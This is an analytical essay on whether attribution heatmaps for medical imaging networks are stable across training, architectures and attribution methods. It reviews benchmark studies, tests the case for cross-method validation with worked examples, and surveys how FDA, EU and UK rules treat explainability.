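Attribution methods also vary in how closely their maps match the regions radiologists mark, and a map can match well without using a model. Arun and colleagues scored localisation with the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every pixel inside the marked region is brighter than every pixel outside it. For pneumonia, the methods ranged from 0.160 for smoothed Integrated Gradients to 0.519 for XRAI. The average of all the boxes in the training and validation data scored 0.465, higher than every method except XRAI, although it is the same for every patient and involves no network. With SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients, an untrained network's maps matched the pneumonia boxes better than the trained network's did.

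The best method differs between studies. Sigut and colleagues summarise a 2022 study in which Saporta and colleagues compared seven methods on several chest X-ray architectures. Grad-CAM matched the human benchmark best, but all seven methods differed significantly from it. In Arun and colleagues' study, XRAI beat Grad-CAM on both diseases.

Sigut and colleagues also describe a study of eye disease by Singh and colleagues, who had 14 clinicians judge 13 methods on an InceptionV3 network trained to recognise three retinal diseases. They found that the most suitable method for one diagnostic problem may not be the best for another. Ayhan and colleagues used three architectures and found that both the architecture and the method significantly affected the quality of the maps. These results concern plausibility rather than stability, so they can't confirm a reversal in stability rankings, but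 they suggest that no single method is a safe default for every network and disease.

### Networks that change places

The clearest evidence comes from Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested four convolutional networks and four transformers on skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. They applied eight attribution methods to the convolutional networks and two different methods, designed for transformers, to the transformers. They then lowered the images' contrast, compressed them as JPEG files, or added speckle noise, and measured how much the attribution maps changed.

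Lower contrast makes the fairest test, because it left accuracy on the skin images almost unchanged, at 90% to 93%. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell to between 73% and 83%, so some of the maps probably changed because the prediction did. These are the SSIM scores after lowering the contrast, for four of the methods (Finer-CAM is a recent relative of Grad-CAM):

| Network | Finer-CAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
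|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

ConvNeXt has by far the least stable maps under the first three methods but the most stable under SmoothGrad. VGG16 moves from third to second, and the two networks tied for first under Grad-CAM++ take the bottom two places under SmoothGrad. The gap between ResNet50 and ConvNeXt is 0.37 in one direction and 0.20 in the other. Both gaps are much larger than InceptionV3's lead of 0.078 under LayerCAM in the position paper.

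The additive model from earlier shows how much the choice of methods affects the conclusion. These shares are recalculated from the table:

| Methods included | Network | Method | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| All four | 37% | 15% | 48% |
| Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad | 10% | 23% | 67% |

A developer who compared Grad-CAM only with its two relatives would conclude that stability depends almost entirely on the network. With SmoothGrad added, the interaction between network and method explains the largest share of the variation in stability. This is good evidence for the position paper's claim, and a reason to be careful about which second method to use as a check.

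The most stable method also depends on the network. Grad-CAM++ is more stable than SmoothGrad for ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16, but not for ConvNeXt. This conflicts with the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, where Grad-CAM scored higher than the other methods on every network and a smaller ConvNeXt had the highest Grad-CAM score on ImageNet. Differences in the images, the alterations or the layer at which each team applied Grad-CAM could explain the conflict.

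SSIM may exaggerate the reversal. If ConvNeXt's SmoothGrad maps concentrate on a few pixels, most of each map is blank, which raises SSIM. Repetto and colleagues' second measure, the plain distance between the two maps' pixel values, has a similar weakness, and it gives an exact reversal of all four networks between Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad. Their third measure is less affected by shared blank areas. It averages each pixel with its eight neighbours, scales each map to add up to 1, and compares the resulting distributions $D_a$ and $D_b$:

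$$\rho = 1 - \text{JSD}(D_a \,\|\, D_b)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The averaging raises the score when two maps highlight pixels that are close together. If each map highlights one pixel and the two pixels are adjacent, the score is about 0.67 with averaging and 0 without it. If the pixels are three apart, the score is 0 even with averaging, so the averaging only compensates for very small movements.

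By this measure, the order for Grad-CAM++ is ResNet50 and DenseNet121 (both 0.94), VGG16 (0.90) and ConvNeXt (0.74). For SmoothGrad it is ResNet50 (0.77), DenseNet121 (0.71), ConvNeXt (0.67) and VGG16 (0.62). Only VGG16 and ConvNeXt change places. This smaller reversal is the best supported in the study because it appears under all three measures, but it comes from a single trained copy of each network.

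Repetto and colleagues also searched for the most damaging changes they could make without anyone noticing. They altered each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, kept the predicted class the same, and tried to minimise the importance of the pixels that had mattered most. If $P$ is the set of those pixels and $I(x')_i$ is the importance of pixel $i$ in the altered image $x'$, the search minimises

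$$\phi = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} I(x')_i$$

A high stability score on this test may only mean that the search missed a damaging change. With that caveat, the results depend on the disease as well as on the pair of model and method. For skin lesions and retinal scans, no two transformers switched order between AttnLRP and LibraGrad, the two methods designed for them. For chest X-rays, the transformer ViT had the highest SSIM under AttnLRP (0.92) and the lowest under LibraGrad (0.27), while MedViT went from lowest (0.53) to highest (0.39). A ranking that holds across methods on one kind of image may therefore change between methods on another.

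SmoothGrad's results show why claims about stability also need to specify what was varied. Repetto and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, but its maps were the least repeatable in both X-ray studies of retraining. These findings are compatible because SmoothGrad averages maps over noisy copies of an image. This should reduce the effect of a little more noise, but it doesn't make two separately trained networks use the same image features.

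### A check on ten more datasets

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, compares eleven methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. It ranks the methods on six measures, but only one, max-sensitivity, concerns stability. The overall ranking changes a lot with the network. SmoothGrad ranks first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, while Grad-CAM ranks fourth on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-Base.

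The benchmark's main comparison is between methods, but its supplementary tables also make it possible to compare the networks. Lower max-sensitivity means a more stable map:

| Dataset | Plain gradient: ResNet-50 / ViT-Base | Grad-CAM: ResNet-50 / ViT-Base | Order reverses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BloodMNIST | 0.510 / 0.044 | 0.332 / 0.585 | Yes |
| DermaMNIST | 0.322 / 0.038 | 0.385 / 0.980 | Yes |
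| PathMNIST | 0.288 / 0.070 | 0.387 / 0.293 | No |
| TissueMNIST | 0.355 / 0.060 | 0.392 / 0.527 | Yes |
| RetinaMNIST | 0.299 / 0.133 | 0.391 / 0.349 | No |
| OCTMNIST | 0.220 / 0.069 | 0.743 / 0.660 | No |
| BreastMNIST | 0.276 / 0.428 | 0.470 / 0.342 | Yes |
| OrganAMNIST | 0.308 / 0.047 | 0.404 / 0.663 | Yes |
| OrganCMNIST | 0.434 / 0.055 | 0.218 / 0.497 | Yes |
| OrganSMNIST | 0.584 / 0.070 | 0.286 / 0.632 | Yes |

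On seven of the ten datasets, which model has the steadier maps depends on the attribution method. ViT-Base is usually steadier under the plain gradient and ResNet-50 under Grad-CAM. On TissueMNIST and RetinaMNIST, ResNet-50 put practically every image in the same class, so its maps there explain a useless classifier. Without those two datasets, the order of the models reverses on six of eight. On ImageNet, ViT-Base is steadier under both methods, so a test on everyday photographs would not have shown this reversal.

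Some of the benchmark's other sensitivity scores are hard to believe. With ResNet-50, occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output, scores exactly 0.000 on seven of the medical datasets but 0.898 on OrganAMNIST. The paper attributes the same zero score on ImageNet to the method's deterministic sliding window, but a deterministic method only guarantees the same map for the same image, and this test alters the image. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM scores include no such zeros, but the test may have problems that affect them less visibly.

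Even this benchmark doesn't fully specify its attribution operators. For Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the main paper gives 50 integration steps over 25 noisy copies of the image, but the supplement gives 25 steps over five copies, so someone trying to reproduce the scores wouldn't know which settings to use.

### From one patient to the next

The maps can also vary between patients with the same disease. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Consistency*, propose a measure of this called the C-Score. It takes the images of one class that the model labelled correctly, compares their maps in pairs, and gives more weight to confident predictions. It needs no markings from radiologists. The comparison uses a soft version of IoU, which replaces the threshold with the map values themselves. For maps $a$ and $b$, the usual formula is

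$$\text{soft IoU} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The C-Score also emphasises the brighter areas. Elangovan and Ting applied it to six methods related to class activation mapping on DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, across thirty epochs of training on chest X-rays. They identify three ways consistency and AUC can diverge, so a good AUC does not guarantee similar maps.

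It's debatable whether maps for different patients should be similar. If one patient has pneumonia only in the left lung and another only in the right, a model that detects the same hazy texture in both will produce maps that don't overlap, so their soft IoU will be zero. The score would be close to 1 for a model that always relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A high C-Score is therefore reassuring only if the disease appears in about the same place in every patient.

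*ConsensusXAI* also measures the consistency of explanations within a class, but it uses clustering in the model's latent space (its internal representation of the images). Comparing maps within clusters could avoid penalising a model for differences between patients, if the clusters separate left-lung cases from right-lung ones.

The C-Score study uses the same three architectures as the position paper, and all six of its attribution methods weight feature maps. In the skin lesion results, three methods of this kind ranked the networks in the same order, and the reversal appeared only with SmoothGrad. Independent evidence on ranking reversals therefore comes mainly from the two studies that publish a separate stability score for each network under each method.

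| Study | What varied | Measure | Did rankings change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arun and colleagues | Method, training run, architecture, weights | SSIM | XRAI was the most repeatable method on both datasets. No ranking of networks |
| Venkatesh and colleagues | Method, training run, architecture, weights | IoU for repeatability and reproducibility | Integrated Gradients replaced XRAI as the most repeatable method. No ranking of networks |
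| Sigut and colleagues | Method, training data, architecture, weights, labels | Rank correlation by sector | Xception was the most repeatable network. No separate ranking for each method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input, method | Correlation between changes in map and prediction | Main results give only the best method's scores |
| Saporta and colleagues | Method, architecture | Match with a human benchmark, not stability | Grad-CAM was the best of seven methods |
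| Repetto and colleagues | Input, method, architecture | SSIM, pixel distance, $\rho$ | Yes, for networks and for methods |
| *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* | Input, method, architecture | Max-sensitivity | Yes, for ResNet-50 and ViT-Base on seven of ten medical datasets |
| Elangovan and Ting, C-Score | Patient, training stage, method, architecture | Soft IoU | Main finding concerns consistency and AUC, not rankings |

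## Whether agreement across methods is a sound test

In Repetto and colleagues' skin lesion results, Grad-CAM and two related methods ranked four networks in the same order, but SmoothGrad ranked them differently. A developer who had tested only the first three methods would have reported strong cross-method agreement. The value of such agreement depends on what the methods agree about and how similar they are.

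### Same map or same verdict

Two attribution methods can agree by highlighting the same region of an image. They can also agree on stability, meaning that both maps stay put, or both move, when the model changes. Cross-method validation asks only for the same verdict on stability, but the two kinds of agreement are connected. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the regions one method highlights before and after training, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ the regions another method highlights. The distance $d = 1 - \text{IoU}$ obeys the triangle inequality, so

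$$|\text{IoU}(A_1,A_2) - \text{IoU}(B_1,B_2)| \le d(A_1,B_1) + d(A_2,B_2)$$

If the two methods' regions overlap with an IoU of 0.95 at both stages, their stability scores can differ by at most 0.10. Running the second method therefore adds little when the maps are nearly the same. When the maps are completely different, the scores can be the same or opposite.

The inequality also makes one of the position paper's results look stranger. For one COVID-19 X-ray, InceptionV3's highlights at the two epochs had an IoU of 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++. The two methods' highlights for that image must therefore have had an IoU of no more than 0.56 with each other in at least one epoch, although their published formulas should make them almost identical at that layer.

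### What the 84% figure measures

Most research on disagreement is about the maps. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from three US companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreements. Elangovan and Ting cite the 84% as a finding from "a large practitioner study". Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. They were not a random sample, because Krishna and colleagues recruited them by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups.

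The interviewees didn't compare raw attribution scores, which 24 of them considered incomparable between methods. They looked at which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures, four of which compare the top $k$ features. Suppose two methods explain why a model rates a defendant as likely to reoffend:

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
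|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Prior offences (+) |
| 2 | Age (−) | Age (+) |
| 3 | Length of stay in jail (+) | Type of charge (+) |
| 4 | Type of charge (+) | Sex (−) |

Three of the four features appear in both lists, so the feature agreement is 0.75. Rank agreement counts only shared features at the same rank (0.5), sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign (0.5), and signed rank agreement requires both (0.25). The other two measures use features the user selects. One is rank correlation, and the other is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

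Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to data on criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and ImageNet photographs. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On the photographs, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that, like LIME, switches parts of the input off) reached 0.90. Some of the measures overstate agreement. For the defendants, the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average.

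In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also been interviewed, saw conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input, a simpler method, 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave were about the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition.

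Practice still seems unsettled in 2026. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners and found 16 different attribution techniques in use. Respondents mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), and 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. If developers choose the second method for a stability test in the same way, they will often pick a popular method related to the first.

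Each of these disagreements concerns a single model at a single moment. Such disagreements could occur even if every method ranked the models by stability in the same order, so the 84% figure is not evidence that rankings reverse between methods.

### Rankings of methods and rankings of metrics

Elangovan and Ting also cite two benchmarks of attribution methods. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods by faithfulness, which they tested by deleting the pixels each method rated most or least important and recording how far the network's performance fell. They then correlated the rankings from different settings. The correlation was above 0.8 in 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets. It was never above 0.8 in the nine comparisons between deleting the most important pixels first and deleting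 the least important first.

Elangovan and Ting write that these findings generalise their own. The findings do point to an interaction between model and method, because without one the methods would rank in the same order on every network. But they don't show that the ranking of networks depends on the method. Suppose network A scores 0.9 under one method and 0.8 under another, while network B scores 0.3 and 0.4. The first method scores higher on A and the second scores higher on B, but A scores higher than B under both.

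Duan and colleagues also followed one network through training and found that the methods' ranking barely changed between epochs 50 and 200. A developer may therefore be able to choose faithful methods once for each network and dataset, rather than at every update.

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, reached a milder conclusion with LATEC, a benchmark of 17 methods and 20 metrics. Their rankings of methods mostly carried over between datasets and networks. The difference may arise because they pooled scores from many settings, which evens out chance variation. The exceptions included class activation methods such as Grad-CAM, whose ranks varied more between architectures. The position paper tested only methods of this kind, so its results may depend on the network more than results from other methods would.

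The main warning from LATEC is about metrics. Six of them measure how stable a map is under small changes, and these are their rankings of two methods on images, where 1 is the most stable of 17:

| Metric | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz | 1 | 8 |
| Max-sensitivity | 1 | 12 |
| Continuity (another worst-case measure) | 13 | 1 |
| Relative input stability | 11 | 6 |
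| Relative output stability | 12 | 6 |
| Relative representation stability | 12 | 6 |

A developer can reverse the ranking of these two methods by changing only the metric. Adding a second attribution method to a test that uses one metric doesn't address this.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues later found 362 publications on metrics for explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups, but found no agreed protocol for using them (*Unifying VXAI*, 2026). *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports that training can matter as much as architecture. ViT-Base and CLIP have the same transformer design, but across the medical datasets Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base and occlusion ranked first on CLIP.

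### When agreement is evidence

Measurement theory gives a reason to value agreement between methods. If two instruments that work in different ways give the same reading, they are probably both responding to the same thing, whereas instruments that share a design may agree because they share a fault. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske built a validation procedure on this idea in 1959. They also required that a measure not agree with measures of something else, so agreement alone wasn't enough.

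Suppose a model's evidence has changed, and each of two attribution methods misses the change with probability $m$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

When each method misses a change 30% of the time ($m = 0.3$), both miss it 9% of the time if their errors are independent, but 26% of the time if $\rho = 0.8$. Suppose that half of all updates leave the evidence unchanged, and that each method correctly reports this 90% of the time. After one method reports stability, there is a 75% chance that the evidence is unchanged. A second report of stability raises this to 90% if it comes from an independent method, but only to 77% if it comes from a closely related method whose errors correlate at 0.8 with the first method's.

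The formulas often show which methods are closely related. For a linear model, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the model's weights, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both return each weight multiplied by its input. On the defendant data, Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement within these two pairs and much weaker agreement between the pairs. The high correlation between LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs probably has a similar cause, since both methods used the same image segments.

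Some metrics are also closely related. The three relative stability measures in LATEC share a numerator, which helps explain why Integrated Gradients ranks similarly on all three (11th, 12th and 12th). Counting them as three separate results would overstate the evidence.

Methods can also agree because they depend more on the image than on the model. This is a risk with XRAI, which failed Arun and colleagues' randomisation test.

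### Two heatmaps and a covered patch

In a simple example, an X-ray has four patches. Patch 1 shows hazy lung tissue, patch 4 contains a hospital's label, and the other two are blank. The network's last layer has one feature map with four cells, and the class score is the sum of the cells' values. A heatmap places each cell over the matching patch, but in a deep network a cell can also respond to pixels far outside that patch.

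Cell 1 responds to the haze at first and to the label after further training. The feature map is (1, 0, 0, 0) both times and the gradient is the same everywhere, so Grad-CAM and LayerCAM both highlight the lung before and after. The occlusion map changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1), because covering the label now changes the model's output and covering the lung no longer does.

In a different update, the network keeps using the haze, but the response moves from cell 1 to cell 2. Both heatmaps move to the next patch, while the occlusion map stays the same.

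| What the network did | Grad-CAM IoU | LayerCAM IoU | Occlusion IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched from the lung to the label | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rearranged its last layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The majority is wrong in both rows. Grad-CAM and LayerCAM both assume that a cell stands for the patch beneath it, so they fail together. Yet Elangovan and Ting, who ask for two methods with different mathematical foundations, could accept this pair, because their example of such a difference is pixel-wise versus globally pooled gradients.

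Occlusion can miss evidence that the model uses. If haze in either lung is enough for the diagnosis, covering one lung at a time doesn't change the model's output, so occlusion assigns no importance to either lung. Because this fault differs from Grad-CAM's, stable results from Grad-CAM and occlusion together are better evidence than stable results from Grad-CAM and LayerCAM.

Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a single heatmap is consistent with four situations, because the model may be sound or flawed and the explanation may be faithful or not. If a second heatmap disagrees with the first, they can't both be complete accounts of the model, but the disagreement doesn't show which one to believe. Here the developer could find out by moving the label to another X-ray and checking whether the model gives that X-ray the same diagnosis.

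### If the methods measure different things

The objection is that attribution methods measure different things. If they do, Elangovan and Ting are right to reply that one method can't support a general claim of stability. Similarly, a hospital calls a patient stable when several vital signs are steady, and a normal temperature alone isn't enough.

But if LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ measure different things, as temperature and blood pressure do, they can't confirm each other. They can check each other only if they are imperfect measures of the same thing. Elangovan and Ting treat them as measuring different things in their reply, but rely on something like the view that they measure the same thing when they call InceptionV3's lower Grad-CAM++ score "hidden fragility". If the methods measure different things, InceptionV3 has one property that changed little during fine-tuning and another that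 changed more.

They also ask which result should decide whether to deploy a network that appears stable under LayerCAM but not under Grad-CAM++. Requiring both tests doesn't answer this. Their practical answer is to prefer networks for which the two methods give similar scores. They criticise other researchers for assuming that consensus is always desirable, but a benchmark that penalises variance across methods also rewards consensus.

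### Combining maps, training for consensus, or checking the answer

The researchers they criticise try to remove the disagreement. In 2023, Pirie, Wiratunga and Wijekoon proposed AGREE, which combines several methods' maps into one. Elangovan and Ting describe it as weighting the attributions by each explainer's confidence.

A combined map is convenient for a doctor, but it can hide the only warning. In the example with the hospital label, the two class activation methods each score an IoU of 1 between the two stages and occlusion scores 0, but a plain average of the three maps scores 0.5. Giving more weight to methods that agree with the others makes the problem worse. Once occlusion has less than 0.4 times the weight of each class activation method, the label falls below the 0.2 threshold and the combined map scores 1.

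PEAR changes the model instead. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, treat the amount of disagreement as something developers can control during training. In simplified form, such training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D\big(E_1(\theta), E_2(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction error of the model with weights $\theta$, $D$ is the difference between two methods' attributions, and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe their gains in consensus as modest.

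Larger gains could be a problem. Suppose a disease requires two signs, with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a good model computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$. As in the earlier example from Sundararajan and colleagues, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the weaker sign, while Shapley averaging splits it equally. A worse model computes only $x_1$, so the two methods agree on it. If $x_1$ happens to be the weaker sign in every training image, the two models make identical predictions there, and the penalty for disagreement favours the worse one. For a new patient with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 0$, the good model outputs 0 and the worse one outputs 3. The disagreement between methods was evidence that the good model combined two signs, and training for consensus removed that evidence by favouring a model that uses only one.

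Checking each method against a known correct explanation avoids relying on agreement between methods, but researchers rarely have one. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, distinguish a metric's reliability (whether it gives consistent results) from its validity (whether it measures what it should). They argue that testing validity requires the true explanation, which isn't available for a neural network. Even when researchers build a dataset around known features, a network may learn to use others.

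MetaQuantus is a tool that tests a metric's reliability without needing the true explanation. A slight disturbance to the image or the network should leave the metric's scores much the same, and one that changes the prediction should make them worse. On ImageNet, no metric fully met both requirements. When the researchers added enough noise to a network's weights to change its predictions, the new maps scored as less stable in only 2% of comparisons under max-sensitivity, and in 50% under the local Lipschitz measure. These results cover three attribution methods, so a network that no longer works could pass a max-sensitivity test under all three. That isn't necessarily an error, since a broken network can have very steady maps.

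Stability tests have one advantage over agreement across methods, which is that developers can change a model in ways that let them know whether its explanations should change too. They can rearrange a layer and undo the rearrangement in the next, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. They can also train a copy of the network on X-rays where a label gives away the diagnosis, and confirm that adding or removing the label changes its predictions. These tests show which methods produce different maps after a real change and which do so after a harmless one, though they don't reveal the correct map for every image.

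### What to fix before the test

The developer should define the stability claim before seeing any results, by writing down what will vary (an update, a new training seed, image noise), which metric will measure the change, and which attribution methods the claim covers. For a claim about one device's heatmaps, the list of methods can contain only the one that the device uses.

Three methods with different weaknesses would be a reasonable minimum for testing a claim about a network. Grad-CAM could represent methods that use a late layer, Integrated Gradients those that follow gradients back to the pixels, and occlusion those that use only the model's outputs. Three variants of Grad-CAM should count as one method. The developer should first run the two controls on each method. Grad-CAM's map may well shift when a layer is merely rearranged. If it does, the developer would know that a shifted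 map doesn't prove the network is using new evidence.

The pass mark should mean the same thing for every method, which a raw IoU doesn't. One solution is to estimate the score $S_0$ that a method gets by chance, for instance with Qiu's displacement control, and then rescale:

$$S' = \frac{S - S_0}{1 - S_0}$$

After correction for chance, an IoU of 0.78 with a chance level of 0.70 becomes an $S'$ of 0.27, while an IoU of 0.55 with a chance level of 0.10 becomes 0.50, so the method with the lower raw score has the more stable maps. Any threshold for $S'$ is partly arbitrary, so developers should choose it before they see which networks would pass. They should apply it to each disease separately and require the whole confidence interval to lie above it.

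The developer also has to decide how many methods must pass. Using the same invented error rates as before, and assuming three methods with independent errors, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Networks with unchanged evidence that pass | Networks with changed evidence that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one method passes | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| At least two pass | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All three pass | 72.9% | 2.7% |

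A developer who runs three tests and publishes the best result is in effect calling a network stable if it passes any one of them. Requiring it to pass all three suits a general claim of stability, though this rejects about a quarter of the networks that should pass. The requirement is less strict when the methods are related, because their errors tend to coincide. If the methods disagree, the developer should publish all three scores and limit the claim to the methods the network passed, without seeking a fourth to replace the one it failed.

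## Whether regulators should specify the attribution method

Even without a regulator, a careful developer could choose the methods, the measure and the pass mark before testing. Elangovan and Ting want regulators to require part of this, by having developers of medical AI devices "claiming explainability" name their attribution method when they apply for approval. They also want someone to monitor whether hospitals use the approved method, and new tests whenever that method changes.

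### What FDA recommends now

The closest thing to a US rule on heatmaps is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), guidance on what manufacturers should include in a marketing submission, the file they send to FDA before selling a device. FDA published it in January 2025 as a draft marked "Not for implementation", and put finalising it on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it had moved to the top list for fiscal 2027.

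FDA (2025) mentions heatmaps once in its recommendations for submissions, as an example of a display that users can turn on or off. It recommends that manufacturers describe such displays, who can change the settings, whether a setting applies to one patient or a whole hospital network, and how it might affect users' decisions. It also recommends that the device's labelling explain any visualisation that adds context to the model's output. In an appendix, FDA warns that explainability tools could "significantly mislead users" if they aren't well designed and validated for the people who use them, and recommends testing them. None of these recommendations specifies an attribution method or covers the stability of the maps.

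Some of the general recommendations could still cover heatmaps. FDA recommends that manufacturers describe any processing of the model's output, give enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent model, and explain how the version they tested differs from the one they release. It also considers repeatability studies useful for judging the uncertainty of a device's outputs, but it means repeated measurements with the same device, not retrained networks. A manufacturer that considers a heatmap an output might supply all of this for it, while another might describe only the network in detail and mention the heatmap just as a "heatmap overlay".

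The recommended contents of the public summary include the type of model, the datasets and the plans for updates, but not the method used to produce a heatmap. So even if FDA received a full description of that method, outside researchers might never see it.

### Does FDA require explainability in proportion to risk?

Elangovan and Ting write that recent FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk". The guidance they cite, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is about plans that let a manufacturer get FDA's agreement to future changes in advance, not about explainability. FDA recommends that such a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact.

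The word "requires" is also wrong. FDA explains in the previous version of this guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), that "should" means something is recommended but not required. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes similar language from the August 2025 version.

Elangovan and Ting may have had the January 2025 draft in mind, because they say the guidance they cite deals with lifecycle management, a term in the draft's title. But the draft doesn't support their claim either. In it, FDA says that it intends to take a risk-based approach to deciding which tests a device needs, and that explainability tools "can be valuable". FDA asks manufacturers to validate the tools they include, but in its recommendations for submissions it doesn't tell the maker of a high-risk device to include one.

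FDA does not require explanations, so a manufacturer that finds a standard for attribution methods too demanding can remove the heatmap. If FDA did require explanations, the manufacturer would have to comply with the standard.

FDA can impose binding conditions. When it classifies a new type of device, it can set "special controls" that later devices of that type must also meet. In the draft, FDA discusses using these controls to require monitoring plans, and it could presumably do the same for heatmaps. Congress could also expand FDA's power. In October 2026, a senator released a draft bill that would give the agency new authority over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory professionals.

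### The joint principles, the EU and the UK

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles recommend telling users the logic behind a device's output when that information is available, and define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand that logic. They don't name an attribution method or recommend stability tests.

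The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the features that help explain the output. A heatmap could be one such feature, but the article doesn't name a method or set a stability test.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, rather than because it is on that list, so this right would rarely apply to it.

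The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, the main law for these devices is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to design software for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use but has no specific rules for AI. Elangovan and Ting address their proposal to the European Medicines Agency, but independent organisations called notified bodies carry out most device assessments in the EU, so a European rule would have to apply to those bodies.

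The MHRA's 2022 plan for reforming the UK's regulation of medical software included a project on AI interpretability called Glass Box. The project was about how opaque models can make devices less safe or effective, rather than which attribution method to use.

### Five possible rules

Regulators could handle attribution methods in at least five ways:

| Rule | What the developer would have to do | Who comes closest to supporting it |
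|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the developer | Validate the maps in whatever way suits the device | FDA, in its 2025 draft |
| Disclose the operator | List the method and all its settings | Elangovan and Ting. The FDA scientists' scorecard covers part of this |
| Fix the operator | Keep to the listed settings, and treat a change to them as a change to the device | Elangovan and Ting |
| Prescribe one method for all | Use the method the regulator chose | None of the researchers discussed here |
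| Require several methods | Repeat the stability test with methods that the device doesn't use | Elangovan and Ting, but mainly for research papers |

The best argument for leaving the choice to developers comes from how the FDA evaluates devices that help doctors read images. The main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians make diagnoses with and without the device. If the device's heatmap is on the screen during the study, the results include its effect, whichever attribution method produced it. A good result is more reassuring than any stability score. But the result applies only to the maps the clinicians saw, and without a record of the attribution method, nobody can check whether later users see the same kind of map.

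Disclosure would create that record at little cost, provided it covers the settings as well as the method's name. Suppose a network has two feature maps, each with three positions:

| | Activations | Gradients | Average gradient | Average without the negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | (4, 2, 0) | (3, −1, −1) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Feature map 2 | (0, 2, 4) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

With the original Grad-CAM formula, the heatmap is (1.3, 2.7, 4). If the software drops negative gradients before averaging, as some programs called "Grad-CAM" do, the heatmap is (4, 4, 4). A device that highlights everything above half the maximum would highlight only the last two positions in the first case and all three in the second, although the form would give the same method name for both.

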